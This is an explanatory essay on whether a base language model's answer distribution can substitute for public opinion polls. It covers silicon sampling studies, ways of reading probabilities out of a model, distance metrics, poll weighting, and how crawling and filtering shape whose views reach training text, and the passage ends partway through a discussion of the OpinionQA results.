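# Can a Base Language Model's Distribution Stand In for Public Opinion?

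## What is a base model's distribution, and what does a poll measure?

Opinion simulation uses a large language model to estimate how a population would answer survey questions. A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of writing to assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Much of that writing records what people believe, want and object to, so researchers have given such models poll questions and compared the output with real respondents' answers. In one form of opinion simulation, called silicon sampling, researchers give the model descriptions of people who together match a real population. Some proposals would also use simulated answers in value aggregation, which combines many people's values or preferences into one standard for an AI system to follow.

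A base model and a poll both yield an opinion distribution, the share of answers that falls on each option of a question, but they do so in very different ways.

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it.

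In pretraining, developers adjust a model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in the documents of the pretraining corpus. A base model has been pretrained but not yet made into an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) liken it to an author who can write many characters. To continue a forum thread well, it has to reproduce the views and manner of whoever is posting. There is therefore no single answer to what a base model "thinks" about, say, a wealth tax. The likely continuation depends on whether the text begins like a union newsletter or a column in a business weekly. After a bare question, the probability spreads over everything that might follow such a question in the corpus, including many different answers, a second question or a change of subject. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*,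 Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use the phrase "LM opinions" only for brevity and do not regard the models as having opinions of their own.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example dialogues, followed by optimisation for human or AI preferences, for instance by training it to favour the better of two candidate answers. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, whose training data is public, illustrate how much training comes first. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material and another 50 to 100 billion to extend the model to long documents. The models then go through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement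 learning, which rewards them for outputs that meet some standard.

The line between base and post-trained models is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into midtraining, so their base model has already trained on some assistant-style text. They also removed duplicates and repeated the documents they rated higher in quality. A base model's probabilities therefore reflect a corpus that engineers have edited rather than the raw frequency of views on the web.

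Post-training can also change a model's answers without changing much of what the model has learned. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two judgments: whether an AI had written a text, and whether a statement was true. Simple classifiers could often recover the right answer from a model's internal states when the model's own output was wrong. On average, post-training made the outputs worse on authorship, but it improved them on negated statements, where several base models had answered poorly. Neither task concerns public opinion, but the results suggest that a model's answers may not reflect what it has learned about a population.

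### Three ways to read out a distribution

A base model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens. To get a figure like "40% agree" from it, a researcher has to decide which strings count as which answer.

The method that takes the least computation uses first-token probabilities. The prompt prints the question with lettered options and stops where a letter should follow. Santurkar and colleagues take the probability of each letter as the next token, ignore all other tokens, set the refusal option aside and rescale the rest to sum to one. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Rescaling turns these into 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%, even though the model gave 88% of its probability to other tokens. The method needs one calculation and has no sampling noise. It assumes that a letter stands for an opinion, that the discarded probability carries no information,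 and that the letters and their positions do not themselves affect the probabilities. Later experiments contradict the last assumption.

Emulation builds the distribution from many individual answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave base models the start of an interview transcript that breaks off after the interviewer asks about the participant's household finances, where the reply should begin. The prompt included no answer options. The researchers generated 100 replies per question and had a language model sort each one into one of the survey's categories. To simulate a group, they added a persona prompt, which is text that describes a person or group and comes before the model's answer. Here it was an earlier exchange in which the participant mentions, for example, being a Democrat. Without a persona prompt, the result is the unconditioned distribution.

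Emulation assumes that each reply can be treated as one respondent's answer and that replies are sorted correctly into the answer options. Sorting is a source of error because the judge agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 test cases and could not place 13% to 21% of the base models' replies, depending on the model. Excluding those replies biases the result unless they would have split among the options in the same proportions as the rest.

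Estimation produces percentages directly, without simulating individual respondents. Grief-Albert and colleagues instructed post-trained models to return a percentage for each option. For base models, they wrote a sentence introducing the estimated distribution of a population's answers and stopped before the first number. This method assumes that proportions of opinion are facts a model can learn in training and reproduce, like the population of a city. Because nothing in the output corresponds to a person, percentages produced one question at a time cannot show how one person's views on two questions are related.

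These methods can disagree even when the prompt contains the right answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models to simulate a coin with a stated bias. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias, while written-out percentages and sequences of 30 simulated flips came much closer. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight read-out methods over 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys. They found significant differences in how well the answers matched those of real individuals and subgroups. Both teams used post-trained models, so their rankings of methods may not carry over to base models. Still, a reported match between a model and a public describes one model under one prompt and one read-out method.

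### How a poll comes to speak for a population

Pollsters question people who can answer for themselves, though those people's opinions may not be settled before they are asked. Pollsters can reach only a few thousand people, and probability sampling lets them generalize from those few thousand to everyone else. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for pollsters, defines probability sampling in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) as selecting potential participants with a known, non-zero probability from a known frame, which is the list from which the pollster draws.

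An August 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, shows the steps. Pew used its American Trends Panel, whose earlier surveys supply the human answers in several of the simulation studies above. According to *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), recruitment begins with a random draw of households from a postal address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew then invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. For this survey, Pew sampled 5,602 panel members, and 5,166 answered.

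Weighting then corrects for known imbalances. Each person starts with a weight based on their chance of recruitment, so someone from a group with twice the usual chance gets about half the usual weight. Pew adjusts these weights until the sample matches outside benchmarks on age, education, race, religion, party and the 2024 vote, among other things, and trims the most extreme weights. An option's share is the total weight of the people who chose it divided by the total weight of everyone in the sample.

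*How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) describes the margin of error as the range within which "the true answer likely falls". For a simple random sample of n people and an answer share p, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 5,166 people and p at one half, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. Pew reports 1.6 because unequal weights make a sample less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. For the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, the margin is 7.5 points.

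In practice, only 12% of those approached answered the recruitment surveys, 74% of the people invited from among them agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 92% of the members sampled took part, for a cumulative response rate of 3%. Pew knows the chance that an address receives a letter, but not the chance that the person living there will join, and weighting only partly corrects for this. In 2021 Pew compared online surveys with official figures on 28 measures. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that randomly recruited panels missed by 2.6 points on average and samples of volunteers by 5.8. However, all three randomly recruited panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

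A poll's stated margin of error covers only random sampling error, and real errors are larger. Researchers who analysed more than 4,000 election polls found an average error about twice what most reported margins implied, according to Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* later found that about 23% of 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025 missed by more than their theoretical margin, when 5% should have.

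Even so, a flawed random sample can be more accurate than a much larger sample that wasn't randomly drawn. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with the official record. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents, who were not a probability sample, and it was off by 37% on average. The smaller, a designed survey of about 2,700, was off by 14%. A pretraining corpus is far larger than either, but its authors were not sampled with known probabilities. Generating more answers from a model does not fix this. One hundred simulated replies estimate a share to within about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 to within about one, but this margin of error is for the model's own distribution and does not show how far that distribution is from public opinion.

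### Measuring the gap

To find that distance, researchers need the human distribution and a distance measure. For example, on a question with four ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", the public might split 40/30/20/10 percent and a model 10/20/30/40.

Total variation distance (TV) is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. TV does not depend on the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always gives the neighbouring option and one that always gives "not at all" both have a TV of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps the probability must move. It is the sum of the absolute gaps between the two distributions' running totals, starting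 from the first option. The public's running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the model's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 1.0.

With four options, the largest possible distance is 3, when all the probability must move from one end of the scale to the other. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives an alignment score of 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.67. For unordered options, such as candidates in an election, TV remains the natural choice.

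| Model's distribution, against a public at 40/30/20/10 | TV | Wasserstein distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/20/30/40 (the public's shares reversed) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0/70/20/10 (the first option's share moved one step) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 25/25/25/25 (an equal split) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The alignment score is easy to overrate. A model that gets the public exactly backwards scores 0.67, and an equal split, which requires no knowledge of anyone, scores 0.83. The result is similar on real questions. Across the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, an equal split is an average TV of 0.25 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.55 from the American public's answers, which gives an alignment score of about 0.82. A model has to beat 0.82 on these questions before its score is evidence that it has learned anything about public opinion.

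How a model's distribution is measured can decide whether it comes closer to human answers than an equal split across the options does. In tests by Meister and colleagues, the equal split had an average total variation distance of 0.36 from the human answers. GPT-4's distance was 0.55 when they used its token probabilities and 0.23 when it wrote out percentages.

### Prediction, representation and authority

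Distances of this kind are evidence about whether a model's distribution predicts opinion, meaning that it comes close to what a sound poll would find. This is an empirical matter, and a model could succeed on some questions and fail on others. It could also succeed without any person having taken part.

The claim that the distribution represents people is stronger, because it requires the distribution to include members of the public in due proportion and preserve their disagreements. The political scientist Sidney Verba set out the standard for surveys in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). He called the sample survey "rigorously egalitarian" because its design gives each citizen an equal chance to take part and an equal voice when they do. He contrasted it with letters to officials, campaign work and donations, where people select themselves and the educated and well-off are heard most.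 Writing that ends up in a corpus is more like those letters than like a survey. AAPOR reserves the word "poll" for data that come primarily from human respondents, who were free to refuse.

The strongest claim is that the distribution has authority, meaning a right to count when someone decides which values an AI system should follow. Good polls do not automatically have this authority either. Officials may consult a survey and then act against it, but an election result binds them because people who vote are authorising someone to decide for them. Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's work on survey methods, touches on this difference in Pew Research Center's *Q&A*. Kennedy allows that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but still rejects it as a substitute because the point of polling is to ask real people for their views, an objection that a smaller total variation distance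 would not meet.

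## Why expect a text predictor to know what the public thinks?

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* that base models learn in pretraining to reproduce the statistics of their training text, including its prejudice and misinformation. That makes them risky as products, but a researcher who wants to know what a group believes needs the prejudice left in. A base model also continues a text to match the views of whoever seems to be writing it.

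Argyle, Busby and colleagues built silicon sampling on this idea in *Out of One, Many* (2022, formally published in 2023). They argued that a model has many biases, for and against the same groups, each tied to a kind of person, and that the right prompt can select the right one. Most discussions of algorithmic bias had treated it as a single property of the whole model. When the prompt described a young, upper-class, white man who was a strong Republican, GPT-3's four words for Democrats were "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". When it described an extremely liberal Hispanic man who was a strong Democrat, the words for Republicans were "ignorant", "racist", "misogynist" and "homophobic".

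Argyle and colleagues call these first-person descriptions backstories. They define algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups, and they give four criteria for it:

- Social science Turing test: people cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- Backward continuity: people who see a response can infer key parts of the backstory, such as the writer's party.
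- Forward continuity: the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another in the responses as they are in human data.

"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical thresholds for its four criteria and asks for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. A model that produced the same fluent stereotype for every Republican could pass the Turing test and both continuity criteria. Only pattern correspondence requires a comparison with how real people vary. None of the four requires accurate overall percentages, the main thing people want from a poll.

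### Three studies with GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues tested the largest version of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. In each study, they wrote one backstory for every real participant in an American survey.

The researchers started from a survey that had asked people for four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 wrote corresponding lists from 2,107 backstories. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, 3,592 by humans and 4,083 by GPT-3. The judges, who knew that a computer had written some of the lists, attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to a person, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also guessed whether each writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. They were right for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random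 guessing. GPT-3's lists therefore reflected the party affiliation in the backstories, though less clearly than the human lists reflected their writers' affiliation.

In the next study, the researchers predicted votes using backstories from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The backstories covered race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether the person discussed politics. For 2012 and 2016, they also included home state and feelings about the American flag. Each prompt ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers added up the probabilities of the tokens naming each side's candidate. To compare individual votes, they counted a Republican probability above one half as a Republican vote.

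| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Votes that matched, everyone | Strong partisans | Pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

Across all respondents, simulated and reported votes had a tetrachoric correlation, which is designed for pairs of yes-or-no variables, of at least 0.90 in every election. The 2020 result impressed the researchers because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

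Much of this success comes from party loyalty. You can usually predict the vote of someone who describes himself as a strong Republican. When Argyle and colleagues removed parts of the backstory, party was more informative than ideology, though no single item predicted votes as well as the full backstory. For independents, the match rate was not far above the 50% expected by chance, and in 2020 the correlation was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents especially hard to predict.

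GPT-3's estimates of the overall vote shares are less impressive than its matches to individual votes. Among ANES respondents, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points between 2016 and 2020, while GPT-3's estimate rose by 4. The shorter backstories used in 2020 may explain some of this difference. Still, the year with the most matching votes also had the largest error in the total, so a good score on individuals does not guarantee a good estimate for the whole population.

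In the last study, Argyle and colleagues looked at how survey answers relate to one another. They wrote out the 2016 survey as an interview, filled in a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had GPT-3 supply the twelfth. They repeated this for each question and each of 4,270 respondents. For every pair of questions, they calculated Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that determine each other. GPT-3's values differed from the human ones by an average of only 0.026, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that average. Pairs generally had similar strengths of association in GPT-3's output and in the human data. This is the paper's best evidence for pattern correspondence. But in the main analysis, each pair combined a generated answer with a real one, so GPT-3 had to supply only one side of each relationship.

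### What later work kept

These studies used GPT-3, which is now several generations out of date, but researchers still use the method. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found 75 preprints since January 2023 that used silicon sampling in a substantial way, and 66 of them generated answers a few at a time from separate prompts, as Argyle and colleagues had done. Lam and colleagues also ran their own test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore. The simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, which supports a modest version of the original claim, but the simulated people disagreed with each other less than the real respondents did. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, report something similar for 14,000 Europeans. The simulated answers were close to what is typical for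 a person's profile but barely tracked the real individual's answers.

A good result with one model does not necessarily carry over to the next. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated the study of survey answers in 66 configurations that varied the model, prompt style, amount of background information and randomness setting, using 500 respondents to save money. Thirteen configurations did not produce enough usable answers, partly because models refused to predict someone's race, gender or age. In the other 53, the correlation between human and simulated Cramér's V values ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original GPT-3 output had a correlation of 0.72, and its mean absolute error of 0.05 was smaller than that of any of the 53. The newer models were all post-trained, so the comparison hints at an advantage for base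 models, but too much else differed to establish one.

The original team has become more cautious too. In 2022 they wrote that researchers could "confidently" use GPT-3 samples of American political opinion to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) warned that success on one task does not imply success on a similar-looking one, and that a prompt from a published study may fail with a different model. They now recommend validating every use of a language model in social science.

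### Correcting the mix of people

Even a model with high algorithmic fidelity would have an obvious problem. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public, and Argyle and colleagues say so plainly. Their remedy can be written as a formula, in which V is a vote and B is a backstory:

P(V) = Σ P(V|B) × P(B), summed over every backstory B

P(V|B) is the probability of a vote given a backstory, and P(B) is the share of people who have that backstory. The formula averages P(V|B) across backstories, weighting each by P(B). Without a persona prompt, a base model in effect uses the mix of people in its training text for P(B). Silicon sampling keeps the model's P(V|B) but takes P(B) from a representative survey, such as the ANES.

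So the unconditioned distribution is skewed even according to the leading case for silicon sampling. Any representativeness in the corrected figure comes from a human survey. A census could not replace that survey, because party was the most useful item in the backstories, and pollsters learn people's party by asking them.

The correction also depends on P(V|B) being accurate, a condition that Argyle and colleagues state. Suppose that a population is half group A and half group B, but that 70% of the people who write are from A and 30% from B. Of the writers, 60% in group A and 20% in group B favour some policy. A model that has learned this text perfectly gives a raw figure of

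0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

Giving the groups their true weights changes it to

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

If the writers are typical of their groups, 40% is exactly right and reweighting has removed an error of 8 points. But suppose that A's writers are typical, while only a quarter of group B writes and the rest of B is 40% in favour. Support in the whole of group B is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%, and the true figure for the population is

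0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 35% = 47.5%

Now the raw figure is off by half a point and the reweighted one by 7.5 points. The raw figure is nearly right by luck. Group B's underrepresentation in the text pushes the estimate up by 5 points, and the unusual views of B's writers push it down by 4.5. Reweighting removes the first error but increases the second to 7.5 points, because it gives more weight to B's writers, whose views differ from those of B's members who don't write.

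Pollsters run the same risk when they weight their samples, but they know whom they invited and can study who refused, whereas a corpus has no record of the people who wrote nothing.

A more detailed backstory can solve the problem only if the model has learned what each kind of person thinks. A researcher could split group B into people who follow politics and people who ignore it, and weight each part correctly. But those who ignore politics are the least likely to have written about it, so the model may not have learned their views. The vote study is consistent with this, since GPT-3 matched the votes of 90% to 93% of respondents with a high interest in politics, but only 74% to 81% of those with a low interest. The gap does not prove that missing text is the cause, because uninterested people's votes may be harder to predict from any data.

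### Simulating a group without its members

Argyle and colleagues' version of silicon sampling needs a completed survey with each person's full set of answers. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to do without those individual records. They took only the overall distribution of each of eight characteristics among 5,441 ANES respondents from 2020, and made up each person by drawing a value at random from each distribution. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a post-trained model, how that person would vote.

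About 59% of the real respondents chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Ten random silicon samples gave Biden between 56.6% and 58.0%, and nine of the ten were statistically indistinguishable from the real result. Personas built from real respondents were further off, at 55.6%.

Sun and colleagues present this as a success, but it is odd that the method worked. Drawing each characteristic separately ignores how characteristics go together in real people, so it creates too many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. They replaced the right P(B) in the formula with a wrong one, and the answer improved. If the model's P(V|B) had been accurate, the real combinations should have done at least as well. Most likely, two errors partly cancelled, as in the worked example.

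The method also did much worse on other subjects. Sun and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real answers with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.0004 for the presidential vote in the whole sample. They compared answers group by group on ten other questions, covering subjects such as gender roles, climate change and gun regulation, and the divergence averaged 0.25 for white respondents, 0.58 for independents and 0.63 for Black respondents. A close match on a presidential vote, perhaps the most discussed choice in American politics, is weak evidence that the method can match public opinion on other subjects.

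### Changing the training text instead of the prompt

A persona prompt is meant to pick out one group's views from a model trained on everyone's text. Another approach is to train the model on text specific to that group. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) used what people read, watch and hear. This could capture the views of some silent members of group B, since people who never write about politics may still follow the news.

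The researchers started from BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. They trained each of several copies further on coronavirus stories from one outlet (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio), using stories from the week before a Pew survey in the spring of 2020. Each copy then completed sentences based on the survey's questions, such as one saying that closing most businesses was ____ to deal with the outbreak. The researchers added up the probabilities of "necessary" and its synonyms, did the same for "unnecessary", and compared each total with what BERT gave before the extra training. They then checked whether each copy's scores rose and fell with the survey answers of people who named its outlet as their main source of news.

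The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news stories and 0.24 for a simpler model that only counted short word sequences. Chu and colleagues predicted survey results better when they accounted for how closely each audience was following coronavirus news, as one would expect if the stories had influenced opinion or at least reflected it. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the answers. Chu and colleagues also had to fit a statistical model to real survey results to turn the scores into percentages of people.

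Historical language models apply the same idea to people nobody can survey any more. Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed models trained only on old writing. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, they suggest that psychologists could question such "faux individuals" to study how people in past societies thought. Asking a modern model to play a Victorian is cheaper than training a new one, but Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, warns that the modern model may bring in present-day knowledge and norms. Even after the model was trained further on period prose, human readers could tell its output from authentic text.

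Several such models now exist. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens with a cutoff of 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes the Ranke-4B models, which have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Talkie is one of the largest, with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026).

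Restricting the training text helps a model sound like its period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 to test whether models gave the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that asked for a missing phrase or sentence, Talkie's base model chose correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a version of the same size trained on web text. When models wrote their own answers, the historical ones did worse than commercial models, and no model was fully persuasive.

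However, the correct answers in this test come from books, letters, diaries and newspapers, so a model could score perfectly without representing people who left no writing. Such people made up a much larger share of the population in 1850 than they do today. In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum acknowledges the bias and suggests weighting the models' responses to correct for it. This is the reweighting formula again, and it cannot supply the views of group members who wrote nothing. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to a historical model does not establish what people of the time believed. Models that stop at 1913 or 1930 are also hard to check against public opinion, because regular national opinion polls began only in the mid-1930s. The later Ranke-4B models overlap with those early polls, so researchers could at least compare the two.

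## Whose opinions does a base model give when no group is named?

When a prompt doesn't describe anyone, a base model draws on the mix of people in its training text. Nobody has a list of those people, but researchers have documented many of the steps by which a population's opinions reach that text. Someone has to write an opinion down in public, a crawler (a program that copies web pages) has to find it, and engineers' filters have to keep it. Even then, the final training mix may include it once, several times or not at all.

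### Who writes and what crawlers collect

A small minority of people writes most public text. The most active 10% of American Twitter users wrote 80% of American tweets (Price, 2019, *New data from Pew Research on adult users of Twitter*), and 6% of users with public accounts wrote 73% of tweets about national politics, according to Courthouse News. This concentration need not distort opinion much. Pew Research Center (2019) found that frequent tweeters were much more likely to be women and to tweet regularly about politics, but differed only modestly from other users in many of their attitudes. The comparison excludes people who don't use Twitter.

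Most training text comes from websites. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to see who runs them. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, whereas opinion polls survey individuals. Among the individuals who ran sites, the most common line of work was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Most of the sites that named a place were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

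The web also overrepresents some parts of the world. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021) used web addresses to locate pages and found that 14.6% of its corpus came from Western Europe, which has 5.7% of the world's people. That count leaves out .com sites, whose addresses don't reveal a country. A few sites can dominate a collection. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that 1% of the domains supplied 75% of the documents in OpenWebText, an open replica of one of OpenAI's early training sets.

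Developers rarely crawl the whole web themselves, and many start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new snapshot of the web about once a month. Pew Research Center notes that sites with a paywall or a login are probably underrepresented in it, so it would hold less of what subscription newspapers publish and what people post to friends. A site's owner, who is often not the person who wrote the pages, can also ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt.

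News sites that block AI training crawlers differ in politics and reliability from those that don't. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had rated on both. They found that 58% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets with a record of factual reporting, 55% blocked it, compared with 4% of those with a poor record.

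Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl. The share of text from hyperpartisan right-wing sources grew by 29% and the share from hyperpartisan left-wing sources by 19%, while the share from highly factual outlets fell by 41%. Blocking may not be the only cause, since publishers also changed in those years. The shift matters for opinion research because moderate outlets withdrew and both extremes gained ground. Some outlets that block crawlers, including Le Monde and the Washington Post, make an exception for OpenAI under licensing agreements, so companies that draw on the same web can end up with different newspapers in their training data.

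### What the filters keep

Olmo 3's public data shows the remaining steps in unusual detail. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots that run to the end of 2024.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from the snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rules against spam, adult content, very short or long pages, repetitive text and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
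| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of long passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Common Crawl returns to the same sites, so the first row counts many pages several times and the table overstates how much distinct writing is removed. Still, only a third of the deduplicated pages reached the final mix. The language rule removes what Americans write in Spanish, along with most of what the rest of the world writes.

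Deduplication makes training more efficient, but it discards evidence about how many people hold a view. If 10,000 people post the same form letter on separate pages, removing exact copies leaves one letter, whereas a pollster would count 10,000 people.

Some pages are then repeated again, this time based on their quality. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics and used a classifier to divide each topic into 20 tiers of quality. The classifier had learned to separate ordinary web pages from examples of good text from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. In one example of their sampling scheme, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web text for OLMo 2, the previous generation, was simply the top 10% of a deduplicated collection as scored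 by a quality classifier.

To set the balance of topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and chose the mixture they predicted would do best. This greatly increased the share of science and software pages. Web pages make up 76% of the final mix, academic documents 14% and code 7%. The method is a sensible way to build a capable model, but it weights political writing by how much it helps with tasks unrelated to politics.

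Filters can change whose views remain in the data even when they don't select for views. Lucy and colleagues applied ten common filters to their websites. Removing the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a classifier modelled on GPT-3's filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth kept 38% of pages by news correspondents. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that used a trained model. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Language filters sometimes misclassified foreign names as foreign text, and they penalised pages in two languages.

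Other studies found similar patterns. Lucy and colleagues cite research showing that GPT-3's quality filter favoured high school newspaper writing from wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that filtering with a list of banned words disproportionately removed content related to minorities. But filters do not always favour powerful groups. In Lucy and colleagues' tests, they kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores its pages received.

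### How much of the text people wrote

Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. It was higher on the least connected sites (27.5%) than on the most connected ones (11.6%). The least connected sites include those of small businesses and local groups, as well as personal pages, where someone looking for ordinary people's writing would hope to find it.

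Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used one of the same detection tools and found a lower figure. According to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*, 10% of pages in a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did 35% of those published since ChatGPT's launch. Pew counted the pages the tool flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for the tools' errors and weighted their sample to match the whole crawl. The true share is uncertain, but both studies found far more machine-written text than existed when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

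Olmo 3's web text ends in December 2024. By Visokay and colleagues' growth rates, about 11% of pages in a new crawl at that time contained AI text. Many of the snapshots in Olmo 3's web text are older and contain less AI text. A quality classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations may also favour pages that chatbots wrote.

Developers also add machine-written text deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues label about 58 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining as synthetic. One of the synthetic datasets consists of posts from academic Reddit forums that GPT-4o mini rewrote as multiple-choice questions.

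### From a person to a weight

A person's share of the training text is roughly proportional to the product of four numbers:

words published × chance that a crawler collects them × chance that they pass the filters × number of copies in the final mix

If a blogger's 50,000 words all reach the top tier and appear seven times, they contribute 350,000 words. A neighbour whose 1,000 words appear once contributes 1,000, and someone who talks about politics only at dinner contributes nothing. Pollsters use weights to stop people who are easy to reach from counting for more, but in a corpus those people count for more at every step.

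These figures suggest that a base model's unconditioned distribution should lean towards educated, professional, English-speaking people, but they can't establish that it does, because a group's share of the training text need not match its share of the model's answers. A model trained mostly on software manuals may still have learned what people think about abortion from the small part of the corpus that discusses it. Testing for the lean requires asking the model poll questions.

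### What the first large test found

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared answers from nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with those of the American public and of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. They used OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021. Four of the models were base models, and the other five had further training on instructions or human feedback. The models are now several generations old, but much of the later research has used the study's method.

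The main result was that all 60 groups gave answers closer to the whole public's than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change.

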